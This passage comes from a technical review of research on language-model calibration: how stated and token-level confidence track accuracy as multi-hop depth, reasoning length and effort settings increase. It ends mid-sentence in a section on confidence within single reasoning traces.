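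The output can remove at most $C$ bits of uncertainty, so at least $\beta - C$ bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the answer is usually right. With $|A|$ possible answers and accuracy $a$, the two facts together give

$$\beta - C \;\le\; h(a) + (1-a)\log_2(|A|-1),$$

where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$, and is never more than one bit. If all the answers are equally likely, then $\beta = \log_2 |A|$ and the right-hand side is at most $1 + (1-a)\beta$. Rearranging gives a simpler bound:

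$$a \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{C+1}{\beta}\right\}.$$

For example, with 1,024 equally likely answers, $\beta$ is 10 bits, and a model whose output could carry only 4 bits would be right at most half the time. The ceiling on accuracy stays at 100% until $\beta$ reaches $C+1$, then falls. Wan and colleagues call this the accuracy cliff.

To connect the bound to hops, they assume that the demand grows with the number of hops $h$ and the length of the context $L$:

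$$\beta(h, L) = \beta_0 + \alpha L\,\gamma^{\,h-1}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a fixed number of bits required, $\alpha$ is the number required per unit of context, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further hop multiplies the context requirement. Suppose that $\beta_0$ and $\alpha L$ are both 50 bits, $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the capacity is 200 bits. The ceiling on accuracy is then 100% for up to three hops, 92% at four, 66% at five and 47% at six. A model that judged its chances on five-hop questions from a perfect record on shorter ones would be badly overconfident. Errors that compound from step to step, which Wan and colleagues treat separately, lower accuracy further.

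The theorem is correct, but its application to multi-hop questions is doubtful. If the passages contain every fact in the chain, the question and passages together determine the answer. The remaining uncertainty, in the theorem's sense, is then zero, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. Wan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the context leaves the possible answers about equally likely, which describes a reader who has not yet worked through the passages. Their $\beta$ is better understood as a rough measure of how much work the model has to do. The steep fall as hops increase also comes mostly from the assumed multiplication by $\gamma$, since beyond the cliff the bound only halves when the demand doubles.

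Wan and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models, using artificial questions with one to four hops and contexts of different lengths. They report that accuracy closely followed the predicted curves. But the derivation does not set the values of $C$, $\beta_0$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so a curve of this kind can fit many patterns of decline. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the models became less confident near the cliff.

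The evidence better supports the broader idea that a short output limits what a model can work out. In the chemistry experiment, Astaraki and colleagues also gave GPT-4o all the relevant passages at once. It scored 56.3% with answers that averaged ten tokens, and 78.1% when they told it to reason step by step, which took 262 tokens on average. Searching one step at a time raised the score only slightly more, to 82.0%. How much confidence should fall as problems require more steps therefore depends on whether the model can write out its intermediate results.

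### Confidence measured at each depth

The clearest measurements come from *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026), which studies models that receive a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option, without generating any text. A model's confidence is the probability it gives its top option. One of these models is Jev, a commercial system available through an API. Its developer reportedly used reinforcement learning to calibrate its probabilities.

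Gan, Lee and Kang tested this on two kinds of puzzle, with 120 puzzles at each depth from 1 to 16. In a liar chain, each person says that another person lies or tells the truth. For example, if Omar is honest and Bert says so, Bert is honest too. If Ben then calls Bert a liar, Ben is lying. The question is whether the last person tells the truth, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In an object swap, five people exchange objects in pairs and the question is who ends up with a particular one, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Each puzzle contains as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones. Simple methods based on the wording did no better than chance, so shortcuts are much less of a concern than in ordinary multi-hop questions.

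| Depth | Liar chains: accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) | Object swaps: accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 0.99 | −1 | 77.5% | 0.92 | +15 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 0.82 | −4 | 42.5% | 0.69 | +27 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0.69 | +7 | 23.6% | 0.53 | +29 |
| 4 | 56.9% | 0.66 | +9 | 20.6% | 0.47 | +26 |
| 6 | 44.7% | 0.63 | +18 | 25.0% | 0.39 | +14 |
| 8 | 47.8% | 0.62 | +14 | 21.4% | 0.36 | +15 |
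| 12 | 53.3% | 0.61 | +8 | 24.2% | 0.31 | +7 |
| 16 | 51.1% | 0.60 | +9 | 27.8% | 0.29 | +1 |

Jev's confidence falls with depth, from 0.99 to 0.60 on liar chains and from 0.92 to 0.29 on object swaps. But from depth 3 on, it is higher than accuracy at every depth but one. Over depths 6 to 16, mean confidence on liar chains is 0.61, while 47.6% of the answers are right. On object swaps, mean confidence is 0.33, and 23.6% of the answers are right.

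Confidence drops too little on liar chains and too late on object swaps. On liar chains, accuracy drops by 52 points between depth 1 and the average of depths 6 to 16, while confidence drops by only 38. On object swaps, confidence drops slightly more than accuracy over the same range, 59 points against 54. But accuracy is almost down to chance by depth 3, where confidence is still 0.53. Confidence then keeps falling while accuracy stays near chance, so the gap between them shrinks from 29 points to almost nothing. Comparing only the shallowest and deepest puzzles would not reveal this delay.

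Some of the remaining gap on liar chains is hard for any model to avoid. With two options, the top probability cannot be below 0.5, so a model that is guessing is calibrated only if it gives both options exactly equal probabilities every time. If it gives one option 60% and the other 40%, its mean confidence will be 0.60 and its accuracy 50%. Jev's confidence of about 0.6 on long chains is therefore fairly low for a two-option question, though it would still mislead a user who took it literally.

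Jev's accuracy is at or near chance from about depth 6 on liar chains and depth 3 on object swaps, so most of the sixteen depths provide little evidence about compounding errors. They show how confident Jev is when it is guessing or close to it. The few shallower depths test whether confidence falls along with accuracy, but with 120 puzzles each, their accuracy figures can be off by up to about nine percentage points.

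Jev was also much more overconfident on deep liar chains than on the paper's large mixed test set. Its mean confidence was 13 points above its accuracy on liar chains at depths 6 to 16, compared with about 6 points on the test set's answerable questions.

Gan, Lee and Kang also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each kind of puzzle up to depth 8, then tested it on depths 9 to 16. The training rewarded accurate probabilities as well as right answers. On the longer liar chains, the model was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.54, so it was close to calibrated although it could not solve them. On the longer object swaps, it was right 34.2% of the time, but its wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the training run. The same model, trained the same way, therefore lowered its confidence almost to its accuracy on one task and hardly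 at all on the other. Their own model, SanSi, solves deeper puzzles by applying its layers several times before it answers, but it was overconfident on both tasks. On liar chains of depth 16, it was right 60.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.73.

A second study covers more models but gives a less direct measure. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses conversations about trees of invented categories, in which a category inherits its parent's properties unless a rule blocks the inheritance. Each turn adds a fact, and the model says whether a conclusion now follows. The distance in the tree between the new fact and the conclusion gives the number of inferences. Because the categories are invented, the model can't rely on what it has learned about real ones.

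For five of the nine models, including Gemma-4-31B and two Llama 3.1 models, each extra inference lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 4 to 7 points. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-32B and the small Gemma-4-E4B showed no significant decline, nor did a separate run of Qwen3-32B with extended thinking.

The probability a model assigns to the correct answer differs from its confidence in the answer it gives. A model that assigns 90% to a wrong answer has at most 10% left for the correct one, so the probability of the correct answer falls when confident mistakes become more common as well as when confidence drops. Sadhu and colleagues also define a model's confidence in its own answer, but their results on distance use the probability of the correct one. A decline of 4 to 7 points per inference could therefore come from a model that becomes suitably less confident or from one that stays confident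 and is wrong more often.

They also compared Brier scores for short and long chains, treating a rise as a sign of worse calibration. The score rose by 0.157 on the harder set for Gemma-4-31B and fell by 0.170 for GPT-5.1. But the Brier score gets worse when accuracy drops, even if calibration is perfect. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0.21. A flat result doesn't prove good calibration either. Gemma-4-E4B did not decline with distance, but its probabilities were the least reliable of all the models tested, even on short chains.

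### Stopping before the chain is complete

A model can also show confidence by ending its search. In the chemistry experiment, Astaraki and colleagues counted a run as overconfident if the model gave its final answer with insufficient evidence and after fewer searches than the question had hops. They considered evidence insufficient if the searches had covered less than 80% of the hops, or if the retrieved text supported less than 60% of the sentences in the model's partial answers. They counted a run as underconfident if the model kept searching after it had enough evidence.

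Overconfident runs were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for well-calibrated runs and 73.2% for underconfident ones. Stopping too early reduced accuracy, while continuing too long mostly used extra time and tokens.

DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6, Grok 4 Fast and, most of all, GPT-5 became overconfident more often as the number of hops increased, especially on questions with three or four hops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most stable and showed little overconfidence at any number of hops. GPT-4o tended to search for too long on questions with two or three hops.

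GPT-5 stopped after one search on questions of every depth, which was part of its problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped that early mostly on questions with one or two hops. On questions that each model had got wrong when given all the relevant passages at once, GPT-5 was right about 64% of the time when it answered after a single search, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 79%.

Part of the increase with depth comes from how overconfidence is defined. A model always makes at least one search, so it can never stop too early on a one-hop question. A model that always stopped after two searches, regardless of depth, could count as overconfident only on questions with three or four hops. The rise for GPT-5 therefore shows that its stopping point did not adapt enough to the length of the chain, but not that the model was more confident in its answers to deeper questions. Comparing models is more informative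 because the same definition applies to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided most of the rise.

Stopping early also doesn't show how confident a model was. A model that stops with a 60% chance of being right may be overconfident, or it may treat another search as not worth the effort. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask the model for a probability when it stopped and compare that with the 61.5% accuracy.

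According to Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, Lathkar found that giving a model one confirmed intermediate fact can raise the rate of confident wrong answers to multi-hop questions, before complete evidence lowers it. In the *Things Fall Apart* example, a model told that the author is Achebe might therefore be more likely to give a confident wrong answer than a model told nothing.

A confirmed first step may make the model too ready to fill in the rest from memory, which would be worrying, but even a perfectly calibrated reasoner can show the same pattern. Suppose a question requires three facts, the reasoner has an independent 80% chance of being right about each unconfirmed one, and we call it confident in an answer if the answer's probability of being correct is above 60%.

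| Facts confirmed | Confidence and accuracy | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

With no facts confirmed, the reasoner is often wrong, but its confidence stays below the threshold. Confirming one fact raises its confidence above the threshold, so all its remaining errors count as confident errors, even though its accuracy has improved and its confidence exactly matches that accuracy. Lathkar's finding is therefore a good reason not to trust an answer just because its first step checks out. It is evidence of miscalibration only if confirming the fact raises confidence more than it raises accuracy.

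### Difficulty without depth

Confidence can also respond too little when a problem gets harder for reasons other than the number of steps. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* with a task called LifeEval. They told eleven models a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, and asked for the age at death. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the probability the model stated.

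For the one-year range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being close enough. For the 20-year range, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long found that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and call this the hard-easy effect.

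Models differ widely in how much they adjust their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. On their scale, zero means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a value near one means that it barely adjusts. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and the six models not marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.732. The five reasoning models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.168, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

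This is encouraging, but it does not show that reasoning models would do as well on problems that require more steps. Guessing a lifespan to within one year takes no more inferences than guessing it to within 20. The one-year question is harder because lifespans vary, and the prompt specifies how narrow the range is. On a problem with many steps, the uncertainty comes from the model's own possible mistakes. The prompt doesn't give the likelihood of those mistakes, so the model has to estimate how reliable it is and how far its errors will accumulate. A model could know the life tables well without knowing how often it makes mistakes in a ten-step deduction.

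A problem that needs many steps can also be easier than one that needs a single step. A long sum of small numbers may be easy for a model that can write out its work, while a question about an obscure fact may be almost impossible.

The hard-easy effect suggests another explanation for overconfidence on deep problems. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will fall too little when anything makes questions harder, including greater depth. Jev's results on liar chains fit this pattern, with slight underconfidence at depths 1 and 2 and overconfidence from depth 3 on. To test whether models neglect depth in particular, researchers would need to compare a model's confidence on shallow and deep problems that it gets right equally often. If its confidence were higher on the deep ones, general difficulty could not explain the difference.

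## Stated confidence when models think longer on ordinary benchmarks

Unlike in the experiments with controlled depth, researchers using ordinary benchmarks have asked reasoning models for their confidence after long traces. In some cases the model chose how much to write, and in others researchers controlled how long it could think.

### Traces whose length the model chooses

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tested reasoning models on graduate-level multiple-choice questions, using all 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 500 each of easy, medium and hard questions from SuperGPQA. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens and stated a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. Stated confidence was lower when traces were longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Longer traces were also less accurate on average, a pattern that *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes as well.

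Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend with length for traces under 10,000 tokens. For longer traces, it rose modestly in the smaller models but stayed lower in DeepSeek-R1, probably because that model's confidence fell further, although DeepSeek-R1 also wrote no extremely long traces.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that ECE stays flat while accuracy falls, confidence must be falling by about as many points as accuracy, but the model remains as overconfident as before. On SuperGPQA as a whole, ECE was 0.160 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.352 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. An overconfidence gap of 35 points would be large even if it were the same on short and long traces.

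These models may state lower confidence after longer traces without subtracting anything for each extra step. Suppose a model's confidence depends only on whether a question looks easy or hard. Its stated confidence is 90% on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 70% on hard ones, where it is right 45% of the time. Because hard questions usually lead to long traces, its average confidence would be lower after long traces.

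| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy questions | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 54% |
| Mean confidence | 86% | 74% |
| Overconfidence gap (points) | 5 | 20 |

Mean confidence is 12 points lower on long traces, even though length has no effect on confidence within either kind of question. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows with length because long traces come mostly from the hard questions, on which this model is overconfident. The smaller models' lower confidence on long traces and higher ECE on the longest could therefore both arise without the models lowering their confidence for each added step. If this model stated 45% on the hard questions, it would be calibrated at every trace length, still without adjusting for the number of steps.

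Zeng and colleagues also compared models that share a base model but were trained differently. Qwen2.5-32B had no special training in long reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from long traces, and Skywork-OR1-32B had both that training and reinforcement learning. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals mean confidence if the model is overconfident throughout.

| Model, on GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
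|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.4% | 0.411 | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.6% | 0.217 | 84% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 63.6% | 0.174 | 81% |

ECE fell by more than half, but mean confidence seems to have hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The models' confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.603 to about 0.79 after both kinds of training.

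Training of this kind did not help on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The three models answered only 5% to 7% of the questions correctly, and their ECE was 0.623, 0.702 and 0.624. On SimpleQA and a second factual benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 times, while the two reasoning models declined 76 and 63 times. Since ECE covers only attempted questions, the three figures describe different sets of questions.

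### Raising the effort setting

In June 2025, Mei and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same questions at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's interface offers low, medium and high effort. For Claude, they estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponds to and set that number as the budget. They then averaged the results over the two models.

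On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. The lower ECE doesn't necessarily reflect better self-knowledge, because a model that stayed overconfident and gave the same confidence figures at both settings would have cut its ECE by the full 10.8 points. The smaller drop implies that mean confidence rose by about 5 points. More thinking made the models both more accurate and more confident, and on GPQA accuracy rose more.

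On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly with effort, while ECE rose much more. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, neither changed much. Across all datasets, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100% at high effort, and accuracy fell in parts of that range, for instance among answers with 90% to 95% confidence. Mei and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. That fits the results for SimpleQA and the high-confidence answers, but they also report that calibration improved on average.

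They then looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level. Between low and high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. ECE equals mean confidence when every answer is wrong, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers by those amounts. Models often state confidence in multiples of 5%. Michael and colleagues found in May 2026 that 61.1% of reasoning models' confidence figures, and 91.4% of other models', were such multiples. Claude's 2-point rise could therefore mean that its confidence in 40% of these answers rose by 5 points, for example from 90% to 95%.

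Even a perfectly calibrated model can become more confident in its wrong answers when it thinks longer. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time. With more effort, it states 70% on every question and is right 70% of the time. It is calibrated at both settings, yet its confidence rises by 10 points on the questions it gets wrong both times. This happens because the researcher selects those questions by their outcome, which the model doesn't know. The SimpleQA results are better evidence of harm from extra thinking, because they include both right and wrong answers and confidence still rose by more than accuracy.

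In the version published in March 2026, Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model's token probabilities concentrate on the most likely continuation, which raises confidence without improving the answer. They could not check this because the makers of both models withhold token probabilities. They also cite a 2006 experiment that found a similar effect in people, who tended to report higher confidence when given more time to think, even when their answers stayed the same.

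A simpler explanation may be enough for factual questions. When a model never learned a fact, thinking can give it reasons for a guess but not the fact itself. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned from Serra's age and early career to 1961, with 75% confidence, but the correct answer was 1969.

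### A second pass, and confidence at each step

Mei and colleagues also tried using the extra thinking to review the trace. They gave the question, trace and answer to a fresh session of the same model, which could not change the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. One prompt was neutral, a second asked the model to find flaws, and a third did the same but left out the original confidence figure. In the Serra example, the model wrote in its review that the trace relied on biographical guesswork, and confidence fell from 75% to 20%.

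With the neutral prompt, average ECE on the three hardest benchmarks got slightly worse. The prompts that asked for flaws improved it, except that the third prompt made it slightly worse on StrategyQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini accounted for the improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence figures between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Asking an overconfident model to look for flaws could reduce its ECE in two ways. The model might find real errors and lower its confidence in the answers that contain them, or it might lower its confidence in every answer. Calibration got slightly worse on StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, which suggests that they became somewhat more cautious overall. AUROC would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a uniform drop in confidence leaves it unchanged, but Mei and colleagues measured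 calibration error.

The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Zeng and colleagues asked models to assess their own answers in a second turn of the same conversation. DeepSeek-R1's ECE got worse on five of six benchmarks, and on SimpleQA it rose from 0.324 to 0.551. The second turn helped Skywork-OR1-32B on competition mathematics, where its ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.076. DeepSeek-R1 was, however, one of the models that improved when Mei and colleagues started a fresh session and asked for flaws.

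Mei and colleagues tried a prompt that asks a model for a confidence figure at every step, which the model could then combine using the product rule to account for accumulating errors. On average, the prompt did no better than simply asking for an answer and a confidence figure. They point out that reasoning models already work in steps without being told to. The result suggests that writing down a confidence for each step does not by itself lead a model to combine those figures properly.

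### Guessing how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tests whether models can guess experts' ratings of scientific claims, so despite its title it does not directly show what larger reasoning budgets do to models' own stated confidence. Many claims in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) carry a label of low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels and asked the models to guess them. They did the same with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

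A model that guesses "very high" when the scientists wrote "medium" has overestimated the evidence for a climate claim, but the label doesn't show the model's confidence in its guess, which might be only 30%. The overconfidence that Lacombe and colleagues describe is therefore a tendency to pick labels that are too high. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that longer reasoning makes a model's own confidence worse.

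The experiment did test one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in detail, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On 300 climate statements, its accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. The early gain was ten statements, which could easily be chance. On the cancer ratings, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model was allowed to think, and was still near that level at the largest budget.

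The upward bias in the labels grew from 6% to 21.3% on climate as the budget went from 0 to 384 tokens, and from 15.6% to 35.6% on cancer by 320 tokens. These are tiny budgets for a reasoning model, so the figures mostly describe the effect of brief thinking. They suggest that longer reasoning can lead a model to overrate the support for a scientific claim. Longer reasoning could also inflate the model's confidence in its own answers, but testing that would require asking how likely its chosen label was to be right.

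### Starting from no reasoning at all

Podolak and Verma (2025) report much more favourable results in *Read Your Own Mind*. In May 2025 they tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions, roughly half factual and half mathematical, with reasoning budgets from zero to about 3,500 tokens. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut the trace off when the budget ran out. Yoon and colleagues also forced models to think longer, but they mainly studied how confidence changes within a trace.

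With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and AUROC to 0.80, and the longest budgets raised AUROC to 0.88. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

The factual questions are the most informative, because thinking hardly improved the answers. With 200 tokens of thinking, accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, which means the model became much better at recognising its errors. Podolak and Verma think that the model considers alternatives as it reasons, and that its stated confidence then reflects how much it wavered between them. Asked where Charles Babbage was born, for instance, a model might consider Cambridge, then London, then return to Cambridge and report 80% confidence.

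In support of this, they gave a separate model only the reasoning trace and found that it could predict the stated confidence fairly well. They infer that the original model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and has to explore possible answers before it can report how uncertain it is. That inference goes too far, because an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning is clearly better than guessing, so some information was available from the start. The second model's success shows that the trace contains useful information, but the first model could still have other sources.

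The model was still badly overconfident, even with better separation between its confidence in right and wrong answers. If 63% of the answers are right with a mean confidence of 95%, and the rest are wrong with a mean of 80%, overall confidence is about 89%, some 26 points above accuracy.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, also used answers without reasoning as the baseline, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models without special reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Each model answered directly, then answered again after an instruction to think in at least three steps. All seven were more confident after reasoning, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

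Fu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the token for the chosen option, not as a figure the model stated. That probability depends on the reasoning already written, so it partly measures how well the answer fits that reasoning. They explain the rise in much the same way. In one of their examples, a coherent but mistaken trace led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after typical correct reasoning. The probability still gave some information about whether an answer was correct, but it varied within a very narrow range.

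Another reason for the larger rise on wrong answers is that right answers tend to start with higher probabilities, so they have less room to rise. An answer that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 0.60 can gain up to 40.

The calibration figures avoid this problem and are more mixed. Reasoning increased ECE for five of the seven models, including from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced ECE slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.21 to 0.18. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, ECE rose for all seven. Accuracy cannot change on those questions, so any rise in confidence is easier to see. But selecting questions by the model's answers can mislead for the same reason as selecting the ones it always gets wrong, so the results for all questions are the fairer comparison.

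### Newer models at several effort settings

Tests of newer models in 2026 have generally found that raising reasoning effort beyond a modest level makes little difference to calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 private four-option questions, three times each. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875.

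GPT-5's Brier score improved when reasoning effort rose from low to standard, but not when it rose further. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so the first improvement may only mean that GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Longer thinking is also of little use on half the benchmark, where 50 questions ask for a specific word from a known text and another 50 ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. OpenAI's models sometimes refused the word questions on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which could shift the comparison if refusals varied with effort.

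Scores varied far more among other models in the same test than among the three GPT-5 settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Not all recent models are overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

Reasoning effort mattered even less in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (March 2026), where models graded students' answers and stated their confidence in each grade. Across low, medium and high effort, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B varied by at most 1.2 points and its ECE by at most 0.009. Switching to a model trained to think made a bigger difference on one set of chemistry answers. The thinking version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded 77.5% of them correctly with an ECE of 0.142, compared with 71.7% and 0.197 for the ordinary version.

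In April 2026, Hobor and colleagues asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give each estimate an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Higher effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, which is the right change for overconfident models, but the share that contained the true value did not change significantly.

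Two features of the experiment complicate this result. Some models gave few valid answers at low effort, and the questions they did answer tended to be easier. DeepSeek's model failed to give a valid answer 88.8% of the time at low effort because it used up its 2,000 tokens before answering. The prompt wording may also have encouraged narrow ranges. One example prompt includes the phrase "a 95% confidence interval". In a large survey, such an interval usually describes only sampling error and can be very narrow. A model that gave this kind of interval would look overconfident at every effort level, however uncertain its estimate of the figure itself was.

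One claim that heavy reasoning damages calibration rests on a misreading of the confidence figures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Nel concluded that enhanced reasoning made calibration worse. The prompt asked each model for its confidence that the answer was "yes". But GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, although it must often have predicted "no" to be right 65.3% of the time. It evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose.

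Nel's ECE treats those figures as probabilities of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counts as a serious error. GPT-5.2's mean confidence of 80.1% was about 15 points above its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.5's mean confidence was between 4 and 5 points above its accuracy. GPT-5.2 was still more overconfident, but Nel tested it at only one effort setting, so the difference is not evidence of how effort affects confidence.

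*Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after solving a problem. Confidence was often better calibrated afterwards, as expected, since the model then has more information. But on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Working through the problems made its confidence less accurate as a probability and less useful for spotting errors. This is the most worrying recent result for long deductions, although it comes from one model in one domain.

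More reasoning effort can still improve the answers of recent models. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (October 2026), GPT-5.5 listed 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, and more of them could be verified at high effort than at low. Some increase in confidence would therefore be justified, but GPT-5.5 was not asked how confident it was in the references.

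### Why the studies disagree

The starting point explains much of the disagreement. Consider an invented model at three levels of thinking.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Confidence in right answers | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Overconfidence gap (points) | 50 | 29 | 33 |

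Comparing the first two columns shows that reasoning makes confidence far more informative and narrows the gap, much as Podolak and Verma found. Comparing the last two shows confidence rising on wrong answers while accuracy barely improves, as Mei and colleagues found on SimpleQA. Both conclusions are correct for the same model. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (June 2026) sets its budgets through prompt instructions, such as not to show intermediate reasoning, so even a "low" budget can mean different things in different experiments.

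The results also depend on the metric. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's AUROC improved while the model remained 26 points overconfident. Any persuasive trace can raise the probability of an answer token, even if the model would state lower confidence when asked. This may be why Fu and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers rose while Podolak and Verma found that it fell, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

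The remaining differences come largely from the task. Extra thinking tends to raise accuracy on questions that a model can work out, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence rises somewhat. When a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know, accuracy has little room to improve, so any increase in confidence widens the gap. Across the five benchmarks that Mei and colleagues used, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as it would be for an overconfident model that stated the same confidence on every benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the weakest correlation, at −0.69, which suggests that its confidence adjusted more to difficulty.

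DeepSeek-R1 is the best sign that training can also lower confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, Zeng and colleagues found that it was right 68.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.082, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in long reasoning, was right 48.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.354. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence was about 77% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84% for DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning is not the only difference in how the two were trained, and the other differences may have contributed to this gap.

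## How confidence moves within a single trace

If a model ends a trace with 80% confidence in its answer, its confidence may have fallen from 95% as it found reasons for doubt, or risen from 50% as it kept to its first guess. To tell these cases apart, researchers cut the trace at several points, make the model answer at each one, and record its confidence.

Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and had the model give an answer and a confidence range at each. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues cut at every "Wait", made the model answer there, and averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Both methods measure confidence in the answer the model gives at the cut. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability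 of the model's final answer after each earlier step, even where the model would still have chosen a different answer.

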